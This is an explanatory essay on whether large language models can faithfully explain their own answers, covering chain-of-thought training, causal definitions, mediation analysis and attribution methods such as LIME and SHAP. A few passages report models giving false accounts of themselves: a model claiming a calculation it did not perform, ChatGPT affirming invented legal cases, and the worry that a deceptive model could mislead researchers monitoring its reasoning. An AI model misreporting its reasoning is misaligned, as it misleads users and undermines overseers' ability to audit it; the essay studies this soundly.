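# Whether large language models can explain what caused their decisions

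## How a language model reaches an answer, and what it means to call it a black box

A large language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple arithmetic units. It takes in a text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People ask them consequential questions about loans, diagnoses and law, and those affected by an answer may want to know why the model gave it. A common reply is that nobody can say, because the model is a "black box". That phrase covers several different claims, some of which are true for one user but not for another. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the model gets from question to answer.

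### From question to answer

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) follow the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" through a model in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. The model receives more text than the user typed, because the chat software silently puts a system prompt in front of the question. This is a standing instruction that sets the model's role and tone. The textbook's example is two short sentences asking for concise and correct answers, while the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude runs to thousands of words and word-pieces. The input can therefore contain causes of the answer that the user doesn't know about.

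The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each token's number in a fixed list. In this example, the system prompt and question come to 29 tokens. The software then replaces each number with an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that represents the token inside the network.

The network processes these lists layer by layer. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, every token has its own column of layers. Each layer takes the lists from the layer below, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and produces new lists by multiplication and addition. The numbers that come out at a given layer and position are called activations. The numbers that the network multiplies by are its weights. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, almost all of them weights. Training sets the weights. After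 that, a new prompt changes only the activations, as Jurafsky and Martin point out.

After the last layer, the network turns its final activations into a probability for every token that could come next. One run from the text so far to a full set of probabilities is called a forward pass. For the words "So long and thanks for", the textbook gives illustrative values of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". For the question about The Origin of Species, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability. The software draws one token, usually but not always a likely one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. If the token drawn was "Charles", "Darwin" is now probable. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

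A two-hundred-token answer therefore takes two hundred forward passes, each of which processes all the text before it. Because each token is drawn at random, two people who ask the same question may get different answers, even though the network computed identical probabilities up to the point where the answers diverge. The computation can explain why "yes" had a probability of 0.6, but not why the draw produced "yes" this time.

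### Where written reasoning comes in

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. It began as a prompting technique in which users put worked examples with intermediate steps into the prompt, and the model produced similar steps of its own and did better on hard problems. The model generates these steps by the same mechanism as any other text. Their tokens go back into the input, and later forward passes compute from them. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the thinking. The comparison applies only to systems that use the steps to reason. If a system reaches its answers without a chain of thought, a chain of thought extracted from it plays no part in how it works.

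Newer "reasoning models" write such chains by default because their developers trained them to. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this training in unusual detail. To train a first model, R1-Zero, the team had it write 16 responses to each question in mathematics, coding or logic. A simple program scored each response on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning sat between the proper markers, and the two counted equally. The team deliberately put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. The training algorithm compared each score with the average of its group and adjusted the model's weights to make the better responses more probable. During training, accuracy on a single attempt at AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

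R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, the team added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which made the chains more readable but slightly reduced performance. The team also rewarded helpfulness, judged only by the final summary, and harmlessness, judged by checking both the reasoning and the summary for signs of risk.

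None of these rewards measures whether the written steps led to the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concludes that a model can therefore reach the answer without following the steps it wrote, though this possibility doesn't establish that models do so. R1-Zero's responses grew much longer as its accuracy rose, as one would expect if the steps helped it solve hard problems, and a reward for right answers will favour steps that help. But such a reward gives no reason to expect that the steps are complete, or that they contribute to the answer on problems easy enough to solve without them.

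### Having the weights without having an explanation

Anyone who has a model's weights can reproduce every multiplication that led to an answer, so in one sense nothing is hidden. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) accept that this is a complete description but deny that it amounts to understanding. Even with all the weights, nobody they knew could say how an image network decides that a picture shows a cat.

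Their reason is that a trained network may not compress into rules short enough for a person to understand. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a person who learns three rules understands the strategy and can play without ever losing. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. Image-recognition networks are hard to reduce below about 100,000 parameters, and people can't make sense of even the reduced versions. Much of what a trained network contains is plain detail about the world (that balloons are rubber or foil, that clowns hold them), which can't be shortened. Henry (2026) notes in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that scientists have had the full wiring diagram of a worm with only 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does.

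This is a good argument against a short account of an entire network, but a weaker one against a short account of a single answer. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) distinguishes the problem of grasping a model's overall logic from the problem of finding the specific reasons for a particular output. A network may be far too big for anyone to summarise, yet its refusal of one credit application may depend on just two facts in the file. Finding out whether it does takes an experiment, because the size of the network doesn't settle the question.

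How much of a model someone can inspect also depends on their access to it. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with the hardware can run the model, record its activations, change them and run it again. Others keep the weights private and offer access only through an app or a programming interface (API) that takes in text and returns text. A hospital or bank using an API can vary the question and see how the answer changes, but it can't see the activations and must take the developer's word for anything that depends on them.

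### Four claims in one phrase

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale popularised "black box" in 2015 for systems whose inputs and outputs are in view while the passage from one to the other is not. As *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) observes, the phrase has always done two jobs, as a statement of ignorance and as a complaint that opacity blocks public scrutiny. Applied to language models, it now runs together at least four claims:

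- (a) Users cannot see inside the model.
- (b) Nobody can trace the computation behind a given answer.
- (c) The model cannot truthfully report what caused its answer.
- (d) The model's written reasoning is not what produced the answer.

Claim (a) is about access. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) says that organisations adopting a model start at an informational disadvantage because they cannot see what it has learned. This is true of closed models but false of published ones, and Henry is right to call it a limit of access rather than of the technology. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the same distinction in 2019, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) takes up, between models that are opaque to outsiders because they are proprietary and models that are opaque to everybody because they are complex.

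People who build the models also make claim (b), that the models are opaque to everybody. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page for the company's research into the insides of its models, opens by saying that nobody really knows how modern language models work internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that when a model summarises a financial document, its developers have no precise idea why it chooses some words over others. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) goes further and calls such models opaque both in practice and in principle. Opacity in principle is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essay, which describes researchers following parts of the computation behind some answers. A defensible version of (b) would be that nobody can yet follow all of the computation,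 or follow even parts of it for every answer.

Claim (c) moves from what people can find out to what the model can tell them. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a requested explanation is just another run of the model, without access to the run it is supposed to explain. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton similarly tells its clients in *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) that if they ask a model why it gave an output, the reply "almost certainly won't be accurate."

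Claim (d) concerns text that comes before the answer and so could have helped to cause it. Its best-known source is *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), though the paper's position is milder than the slogan. It argues that chains of thought often diverge from the computation that matters and that nobody should treat one as an explanation without further checks. A reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), objects that a chain that fails to mention some influence may only be incomplete, like any summary, and can still describe real steps. A chain that played no part in the answer is useless as an explanation of it, whereas an incomplete one could be accurate but omit the one thing a reader needed to know.

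In practice, some of the four claims can hold when others don't. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, told Fortune (2025) about a case in which a model's explanation was that it had run a calculation, but his team's tracing methods found no evidence of one. The explanation appears to be false, which is consistent with (c), and the researchers could suspect this only because (b) was not entirely true. None of the four claims is about how well models reason about causes in the world, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure, which is a separate question with its own literature.

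### Who needs to know

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a US lender that turns down a mortgage application to state its specific reasons. Amodei cites mortgages as a field where opacity is a legal barrier to using these models. Debevoise reads the duty more narrowly: the applicant is entitled to the main factors, such as a low credit score and too much debt, but not to a full account of how the system weighed everything. On that reading, a lender could comply even if (b) were entirely true, provided it had some other way to establish the main factors. A lender that relied on the model to name them would risk violating the Act if (c) is true, because even a short list of reasons has to be accurate.

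The danger for a doctor is that a model bases a recommendation on an accidental pattern in its training data but gives a clinical rationale that sounds right. Barez and colleagues tried to measure how much research takes such rationales at face value. They collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from each, and found that 21.7% had central claims that depend on the chain reflecting the model's real computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers. The percentages are rough because the samples for single fields are small and a language model did the classifying, but the practice is evidently common. Besides the rationale, doctors can consider how reliable the system is. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* notes that knowing this can help to justify accepting or overriding the system's output, even when its workings are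 obscure.

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of a "right to explanation" to the European Union's data protection regulation, which would bring disputes about automated decisions before judges. Courts also encounter the problem when lawyers use the models. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had checked by asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were and that legal databases held them. Although he asked about a fact rather than a cause, he made the error described in (c) by treating a second output as an inspection of the first.

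Safety researchers want explanations for a different reason, to find out whether a model is pursuing something its developers did not intend. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, this involves auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards (*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). Some of that monitoring consists of reading chains of thought, which is less useful to the extent that (d) is true. Asking the model directly is no substitute, because a model that deceives its users could also deceive researchers about itself.

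One objection to all this is that people are black boxes too. Debevoise asks whether a loan officer really knows how much her view of the economy counted in a refusal, or why she doubted an applicant's second income. She probably doesn't, and it seems fair not to demand a complete causal account from a machine when nobody demands one from her. But nobody can return her to the moment before she decided, change one line of the application and see whether she decides differently. Researchers studying a neural network, as Lillicrap and Kording remark, have all the information and can run any experiment they like.

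## What a causal account of a decision has to show

Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications, the model recommends refusing one, and the bank tells the applicant that her debts were the reason. This causal claim can be false even if she has large debts and large debts are a good reason to refuse a loan, because the model may have responded to something else in her file. We need to know what would make such a claim true before we can judge any method of explanation.

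### Changing one thing at a time

A barometer's reading often falls before a storm, but turning the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. Low air pressure causes both the falling reading and the storm, so the correlation disappears when someone sets the needle without regard to the pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this case to explain the interventionist view of causation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward developed in different versions. On this view, X causes Y if an intervention that changes X, without affecting Y in any other way, would change Y. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to the value x, as distinct from observing that value. A storm is likely given an observed low reading, but no more likely than usual given do(low reading).

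Woodward spells out "touches nothing else" in four conditions. The intervention alone must fix the value of X, overriding whatever normally determines it. It must not affect Y except through X, as it would if patients recovered because taking any pill reassured them. It must not result from something that affects Y other than through X. And it must leave Y's other causes as they were.

Edits to a prompt easily break the rule against bypassing. Deleting the sentence about the applicant's debts also shortens the file, and may leave the next sentence opening with a "however" that refers to nothing. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that removing a comma can change a model's output. A sensible control is to make several edits that leave the information about debts unchanged and measure how much the answer changes.

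One changed answer also proves little when the software draws its tokens at random. The size of the effect for a given file is how much the probability of a refusal changes when large debts are replaced with, say, small ones and everything else in the file stays the same. The effect could be quite different in another file, since debts might count heavily against a low earner and hardly at all against a high one.

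*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) separates general causal claims, such as the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, from claims about one event, such as the claim that David's thirty years of smoking caused his lung cancer. A bank that has tested thousands of files may know that debts generally lower the chance of approval, but the applicant asked what caused her own refusal.

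### When removing a cause changes nothing

The obvious test of what caused a single event is whether the event would have happened without the supposed cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes this "but-for" test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, where courts decide who must pay for a harm.

The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the outcome. Suppose the applicant's file records a recent bankruptcy as well as her debts, and the model refuses anyone who has either. If we delete only one of them from the file, the model still refuses her, so by the but-for test neither caused the refusal, which can't be right. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and a stock example is a forest that burns down after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes a tree.

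Halpern repairs the test by allowing changes to several facts together, and by allowing other facts to stay frozen at the values they actually had. A set of facts is then a cause of an outcome if:

- the facts and the outcome both occurred;
- giving those facts different values, while freezing some chosen set of other facts (possibly none) at their actual values, would have prevented the outcome;
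- no smaller set of the facts would do.

Preventing the forest fire requires changing both the match and the lightning, so together they are a cause, and each is what Halpern calls "part of a cause". If the fire had needed both to start, each would have been a cause on its own. The difference matters to the loan applicant because, if the bank names only her debts, she could pay them off and still be refused.

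Freezing facts handles a harder case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's was just behind and would have shattered it otherwise. By the but-for test, Suzy's throw wasn't a cause, since the bottle would have broken anyway. Halpern freezes the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. With that fact frozen, the bottle would have survived if Suzy hadn't thrown, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, whichever facts one freezes.

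A model may reach its answer through the reasoning it wrote, but also be able to reach the same answer directly if that reasoning were missing. An experimenter who deletes the reasoning and gets the same answer therefore hasn't shown that it had no effect when it was there. Geneticists have the same problem with backup genes, which become active only when the main ones fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can hold the backup gene inactive, vary the main gene, and see what happens to the trait.

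A cause can also be hard to detect because its effects cancel out. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a birth-control pill that doctors suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevented pregnancies, which cause clots too. If the two effects had been equal, the rate of clots would have been the same with or without the pill, even though the pill was causing some of them.

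### Inputs, reasoning steps and mechanism

Under Halpern's definition, what counts as a cause depends on which variables someone has chosen to include. Adding variables for how the fire came about makes the lightning a cause in its own right instead of part of one. Halpern defends this result, arguing that anyone who includes those variables evidently cares about the mechanism. He also admits that he knows of no way to prove any definition of causation right, and that the best one can do is show that it's useful.

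For a language model, the choice of variables mostly comes down to a choice between three levels of account. An account of the inputs names the parts of the prompt that mattered, such as the debts, the bankruptcy or a line in the system prompt. Anyone who can send text to the model can test it, by changing the text and running the model again. An account of the reasoning names the steps in the chain of thought that mattered, and to test it one changes those steps and leaves the prompt alone. An account of the mechanism names what the network computed. It might hold that certain activations in a middle layer represented the debts, and that later layers used them to raise the probability of "refuse". Testing that means changing activations, which takes access to the weights. (If researchers claim that the mechanism carries out some human-readable procedure, they also have to show that changes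 to the procedure and to the network have matching effects, a requirement known as causal abstraction.)

An account can be right at one level while the corresponding account at another is wrong. For example, the debts may have caused the refusal even though the model's written reasoning about them did not. This happens if the network responded to the debts directly and would have refused whatever reasoning it wrote. The applicant mainly needs to know which inputs caused the refusal. Someone who suspects a model of hiding its aims needs to know about the reasoning or the mechanism, because the input may look harmless.

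### Faithful, plausible and complete

Much of the later literature takes its terms from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. A text generator trained on explanations written by people will produce text that sounds like a human explanation, whatever the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for her to receive.

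Several common ways of checking explanations don't test whether they are faithful to how the model decided. Readers' ratings measure only how plausible an explanation seems, since a reader who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with an expert's reasons has a similar fault, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should include the model's bad reason. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary tool that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and doubt the others, so they would make better decisions even though the highlights have no connection with how the model decided.

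An explanation can be faithful in what it states but still incomplete, as when a letter names the applicant's debts but omits her bankruptcy. For written reasoning, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* suggests a practical standard, which is that the reasoning should include enough detail for an outside observer to reproduce the model's prediction. Researchers call this property simulatability. The standard helps, but the letter could meet it without mentioning the bankruptcy, because the debts alone are enough to predict the refusal.

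Jacovi and Goldberg think that nobody will find a strictly faithful explanation, which they call a "unicorn". An explanation approximates what the model did, so it loses information, and someone can always find an input where the loss shows. They propose grading faithfulness by degree instead, either for a given model and task or for a group of similar inputs, which can be as small as a single input. The applicant needs the grade for her own file, because a method that is right about nine refusals in ten may have been wrong about hers.

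They also found that existing tests rest on three assumptions that nobody has established: that two models that always agree must reason in the same way, that similar inputs receive similar answers only if the reasoning behind them is similar, and that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. The debts and the bankruptcy already violate the third. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of the three holds for language models, and conclude that tests which alter the input are unsuitable for judging a model's explanations of itself. This conclusion is too strong, since they accept that if the answer stays the same after the words an explanation credits are removed, that can count as evidence against the explanation (though the answer may instead be overdetermined). Much of their complaint is about sensitivity to punctuation and about unnatural edited texts that provoke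 a refusal to answer. These problems involve interventions that change more than one thing, and better interventions would address them.

### Dividing an effect between the prompt and the reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, a line in the prompt can affect the answer either by changing that reasoning or directly. Courts have long faced the same problem in hiring discrimination cases. An applicant's sex may influence her qualifications, which in turn influence whether an employer hires her, but the case depends on whether her sex influenced the employer directly.

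Pearl turned that question into formulas. Let X be the suspected cause, with an ordinary value x₀ and a changed value x₁. Let Z be the intermediate step, with Z(x₀) the value it takes when X is x₀. Let Y(x, z) be the outcome, and E the average over cases. Then:

- total effect = E[Y(x₁, Z(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, Z(x₀))]
- direct effect = E[Y(x₁, Z(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀, Z(x₀))]
- indirect effect = E[Y(x₀, Z(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, Z(x₀))]

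The direct effect is how much the outcome changes when the cause changes but the intermediate step stays as it would have been without that change. In the hiring case, it is how much the number of men hired would change if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The indirect effect is how much the outcome changes when the cause stays the same but the intermediate step takes the value it would have had if the cause had changed.

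These quantities are hard to measure in people. In Pearl's example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. A doctor can't leave a patient untreated and also observe how much aspirin he would have taken on the drug. With a language model, an experimenter can run the model under both conditions and paste the reasoning from one run into the other.

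Take an invented case. A model gives option C in a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.10. The experimenter adds a line to the prompt that hints at C, the model writes new reasoning, and the probability of C rises to 0.70. The experimenter then tries the two mixed combinations, with these results for the probability of C:

| | Original reasoning | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
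| No hint in the prompt | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Hint in the prompt | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The total effect of the hint is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. The indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, and the direct effect is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. The indirect and direct effects add up to 0.55, which is 0.05 less than the total. The difference is an interaction between the hint and the reasoning, because the hint adds 0.15 to the probability with the original reasoning but 0.20 with the reasoning it produced. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the general formula for this interaction, which here comes to 0.70 − 0.50 − 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.05. In a linear system, the interaction would be zero.

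The interaction can even be the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example of a drug that activates certain proteins and then attacks the disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, yet the treatment works. Reasoning that consisted of the words "the note above settles it" might behave like this, since it would do nothing if the note were removed. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, observe that statistical analyses often treat such interactions as a nuisance. Counting the interaction here raises the reasoning's share of the hint's effect from two-thirds (0.40 of 0.60) to three-quarters (0.45 of 0.60).

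Either way, the written reasoning carried much of the hint's effect on the answer in this example. That would be true even if the reasoning never mentioned the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applied the same design to real hints and found that reasoning that leaves out a hint can still carry part of its effect. Such reasoning is a cause of the answer but a poor explanation of it, because a reader wouldn't learn that there was a hint. One weakness of the design is that the mixed combinations pair a prompt with reasoning the model didn't write for it, so the model may be reacting partly to the mismatch.

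### How high to set the bar

People may not meet this standard either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a study in which 52 passersby chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but when interviewers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers suggested it, virtually everyone denied it. This is usually called confabulation, which *Stranger than Fiction* defines as giving an answer, with no intention to deceive, when "I don't know" would have been correct.

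In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name products such as a detergent. The pairs raised the average frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason, and said instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. Among students who read an extract from a John Updike novel that included a description of a messy crib, 86% said the description had increased the emotional impact, but it had made no detectable difference. Students who read the extract without the description predicted that it would have much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain themselves often rely on general theories about what causes what, and are right when the theory happens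 to fit.

The researchers acknowledged that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. They also acknowledged deliberately looking for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. More recent work on a different kind of choice found that people's reports were more accurate. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes or between films that differed in nine respects, and then reported how much weight they had given each respect. The average correlation between the reported weights and those that best fitted the actual choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Other participants who saw all of someone's choices, and could earn money for accuracy, did worse at naming that person's weights, which suggests that people know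 something about their own reasons that an observer can't infer. People seem to report well on features they were deliberately weighing, but badly on influences that would never occur to them.

Debevoise, the law firm that compared models with loan officers, argues that a model's explanations need only be as good as a person's. In its example, a firm that offers a student a summer job can't say how much her Arabic or her body language counted, but it can say that her intellect and communication skills impressed every interviewer. If a résumé-scoring tool could name the two factors that weighed most, Debevoise argues, it would explain about as much as one could expect of a human reviewer. This is a good argument for accepting incomplete explanations but not false ones, and Debevoise simply assumes that the tool can name the right two factors.

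Herrewijnen and colleagues more recently proposed judging explanations partly by their "actionability", the ability to help people make better-informed decisions and act on them. In one of their examples, a model sets out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leaves the decision to the doctor. That seems reasonable, since the doctor can check the evidence against the patient, and it hardly matters whether the same evidence influenced the model. But the loan applicant can't check the reason she was given for her refusal. If her debts had nothing to do with the decision, she may spend a year paying them off and then be refused again. A fluent letter makes this problem worse because it gives her less reason to doubt the explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge the problem, calling actionability a complement to faithfulness and accepting that "an unfaithful explanation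 cannot be safely acted upon."

A reasonable standard would let an explanation leave things out, as long as the causes it names are real and include those that matter for what the reader is going to do. With that standard, we can say what evidence would decide each of the four claims people make when they call a model a black box. Claims (b), (c) and (d) can hold for one answer and fail for another, so a single good result refutes "never" but doesn't show how often the claim is true.

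| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Users cannot see inside the model. | The developer offers only text in and text out, with no access to weights or activations. | Users can download the weights, record the activations and change them. |
| (b) Nobody can trace the computation behind a given answer. | Researchers change the internal parts that their best account names, with any backup routes held inactive, and the answer doesn't move as the account predicts. | Changing those parts moves the answer as predicted, and the parts account for most of the effect. |
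| (c) The model cannot truthfully report what caused its answer. | Changing the factors that the model names leaves the answer alone, while changing factors that it omits moves it. | The factors that the model names match the measured effects, even where an outside observer would have guessed wrong. |
| (d) The model's written reasoning is not what produced the answer. | With the prompt held fixed, swapping in different reasoning leaves the probability of the answer unchanged. | With the prompt held fixed, swapping in different reasoning changes the answer, and the indirect effect is a large share of the total. |

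## Attributing an answer to parts of the input

The refused loan applicant wants to know which facts in her file led to the decision. Feature attribution methods give each part of the input a score for its contribution to the answer. Researchers developed most of the well-known methods before large language models, to explain programs that sort inputs into a few categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. The scores are post-hoc explanations because they play no part in the decision. Nearly all of these methods estimate what the model would have done if part of the input had been missing, and they differ mainly in what counts as "missing".

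### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". To explain why a model put a text in some category, LIME does the following:

1. Make thousands of copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives to the category.
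3. Weight each copy by how closely it resembles the original text.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts those probabilities by adding up one number for each word present, using only a handful of words.

The numbers in the formula are the scores. The method needs only the model's outputs, so an outsider can use it through an API. With 5,000 copies, an explanation took under three seconds on a laptop for a fairly simple model and about ten minutes for a large image network.

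One of the paper's examples shows why people wanted such a tool. A program that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right 94% of the time on posts it hadn't seen. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The program had learned a quirk of the collection, which nobody could have detected from its accuracy alone.

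The formula in step 4 only adds up the words' separate effects, so it fits badly when the effect of one word depends on another. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that users can at least measure the fit on the altered copies. The explanation also depends on which copies the software happens to draw, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty.

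### SHAP and the words "not good"

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models, with parts of the input as the players, and called the result SHAP. Suppose we start with none of the words and add them one at a time in some order, noting how much each addition changes the model's output. A word's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order:

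φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of words, S ranges over every set of words that excludes word i, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the share of word orderings in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the model's actual output and its output when no features are known. Second, missing features score zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features, that feature's score doesn't fall.

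Like LIME, SHAP needs only the model's outputs, but an exact calculation covers all 2ⁿ combinations of n words. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP reduces the computation by sampling combinations. It then fits a LIME-style formula, weighting the samples so that the formula's coefficients approximate the Shapley values. SHAP typically replaces a missing feature with values from other examples and averages the resulting outputs.

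Consider an invented model that scores how positive a text is. It gives 0.5 to an empty text, 0.9 to "good", 0.3 to "not" and 0.1 to "not good". There are two orders in which to add the words, so:

- "not" receives ½ × [(0.3 − 0.5) + (0.1 − 0.9)] = −0.5
- "good" receives ½ × [(0.9 − 0.5) + (0.1 − 0.3)] = +0.1

The two scores add up to −0.4, the difference between 0.1 and 0.5, as they should. But if we delete "good" from the real sentence, the output rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The word gets a positive score even though it made the output less positive.

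The arithmetic is correct. The Shapley value averages the effect of "good" after "not", which lowers the output by 0.2, with its effect on its own, which raises the output by 0.4. Someone deciding which word to change needs only the effect after "not".

The model in the last section refused anyone with either large debts or a bankruptcy, so deleting one of them from the applicant's file changed nothing. By averaging, Shapley values give each fact half the responsibility for the refusal, which is more sensible than giving both zero. But each fact also gets half if the model refuses only people who have both. The applicant therefore can't tell from the scores whether she must fix both problems to get her loan, as in the original case, or could fix either one.

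### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one number in the input changes slightly. Software with access to the model's weights can compute the gradients for all the input numbers at once by working backwards through the network. However, the gradient can be zero even for an important input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simple example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

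Their solution, integrated gradients, is to add up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral input, the baseline, to the real one. For input number i:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, and α moves from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), so users can check the calculation. The software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

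The result depends on the baseline. For pictures, Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image. For text, they set every embedding to zero, which corresponds to no actual text. They justify this by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding stands for a word with no importance.

Sundararajan and colleagues also show that two well-founded methods can disagree even when both are implemented correctly. Take a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, because it is the smaller number at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 until both numbers have replaced their baseline values. They call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

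### Attention weights

Attention weights set how much information a layer mixes into a token's column from each of the other tokens. The weights are positive and add up to one, so they look like scores for how much each token matters. Anyone who can read the model's activations can get them from a single forward pass.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights show which words led to a model's output. It used recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with one layer of attention added. Ranking words by attention gave results that agreed only weakly with ranking them by gradients, with average correlations between 0.08 and 0.47 across datasets, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Attention agreed no better with the effect of deleting each word, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.44. In a simpler network that handled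 each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients was higher, between 0.48 and 0.84.

They then held the rest of the network fixed and searched for different attention weights that gave the same output. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", but the network scored the review 0.01 for positive sentiment with both. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006.

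Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the correlations were weak but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights using parts that were trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without producing a network that would compute the replacements. The actual weights may also have contributed to an answer even if other weights could have led to the same one. The backup causes described in the last section raise the same difficulty.

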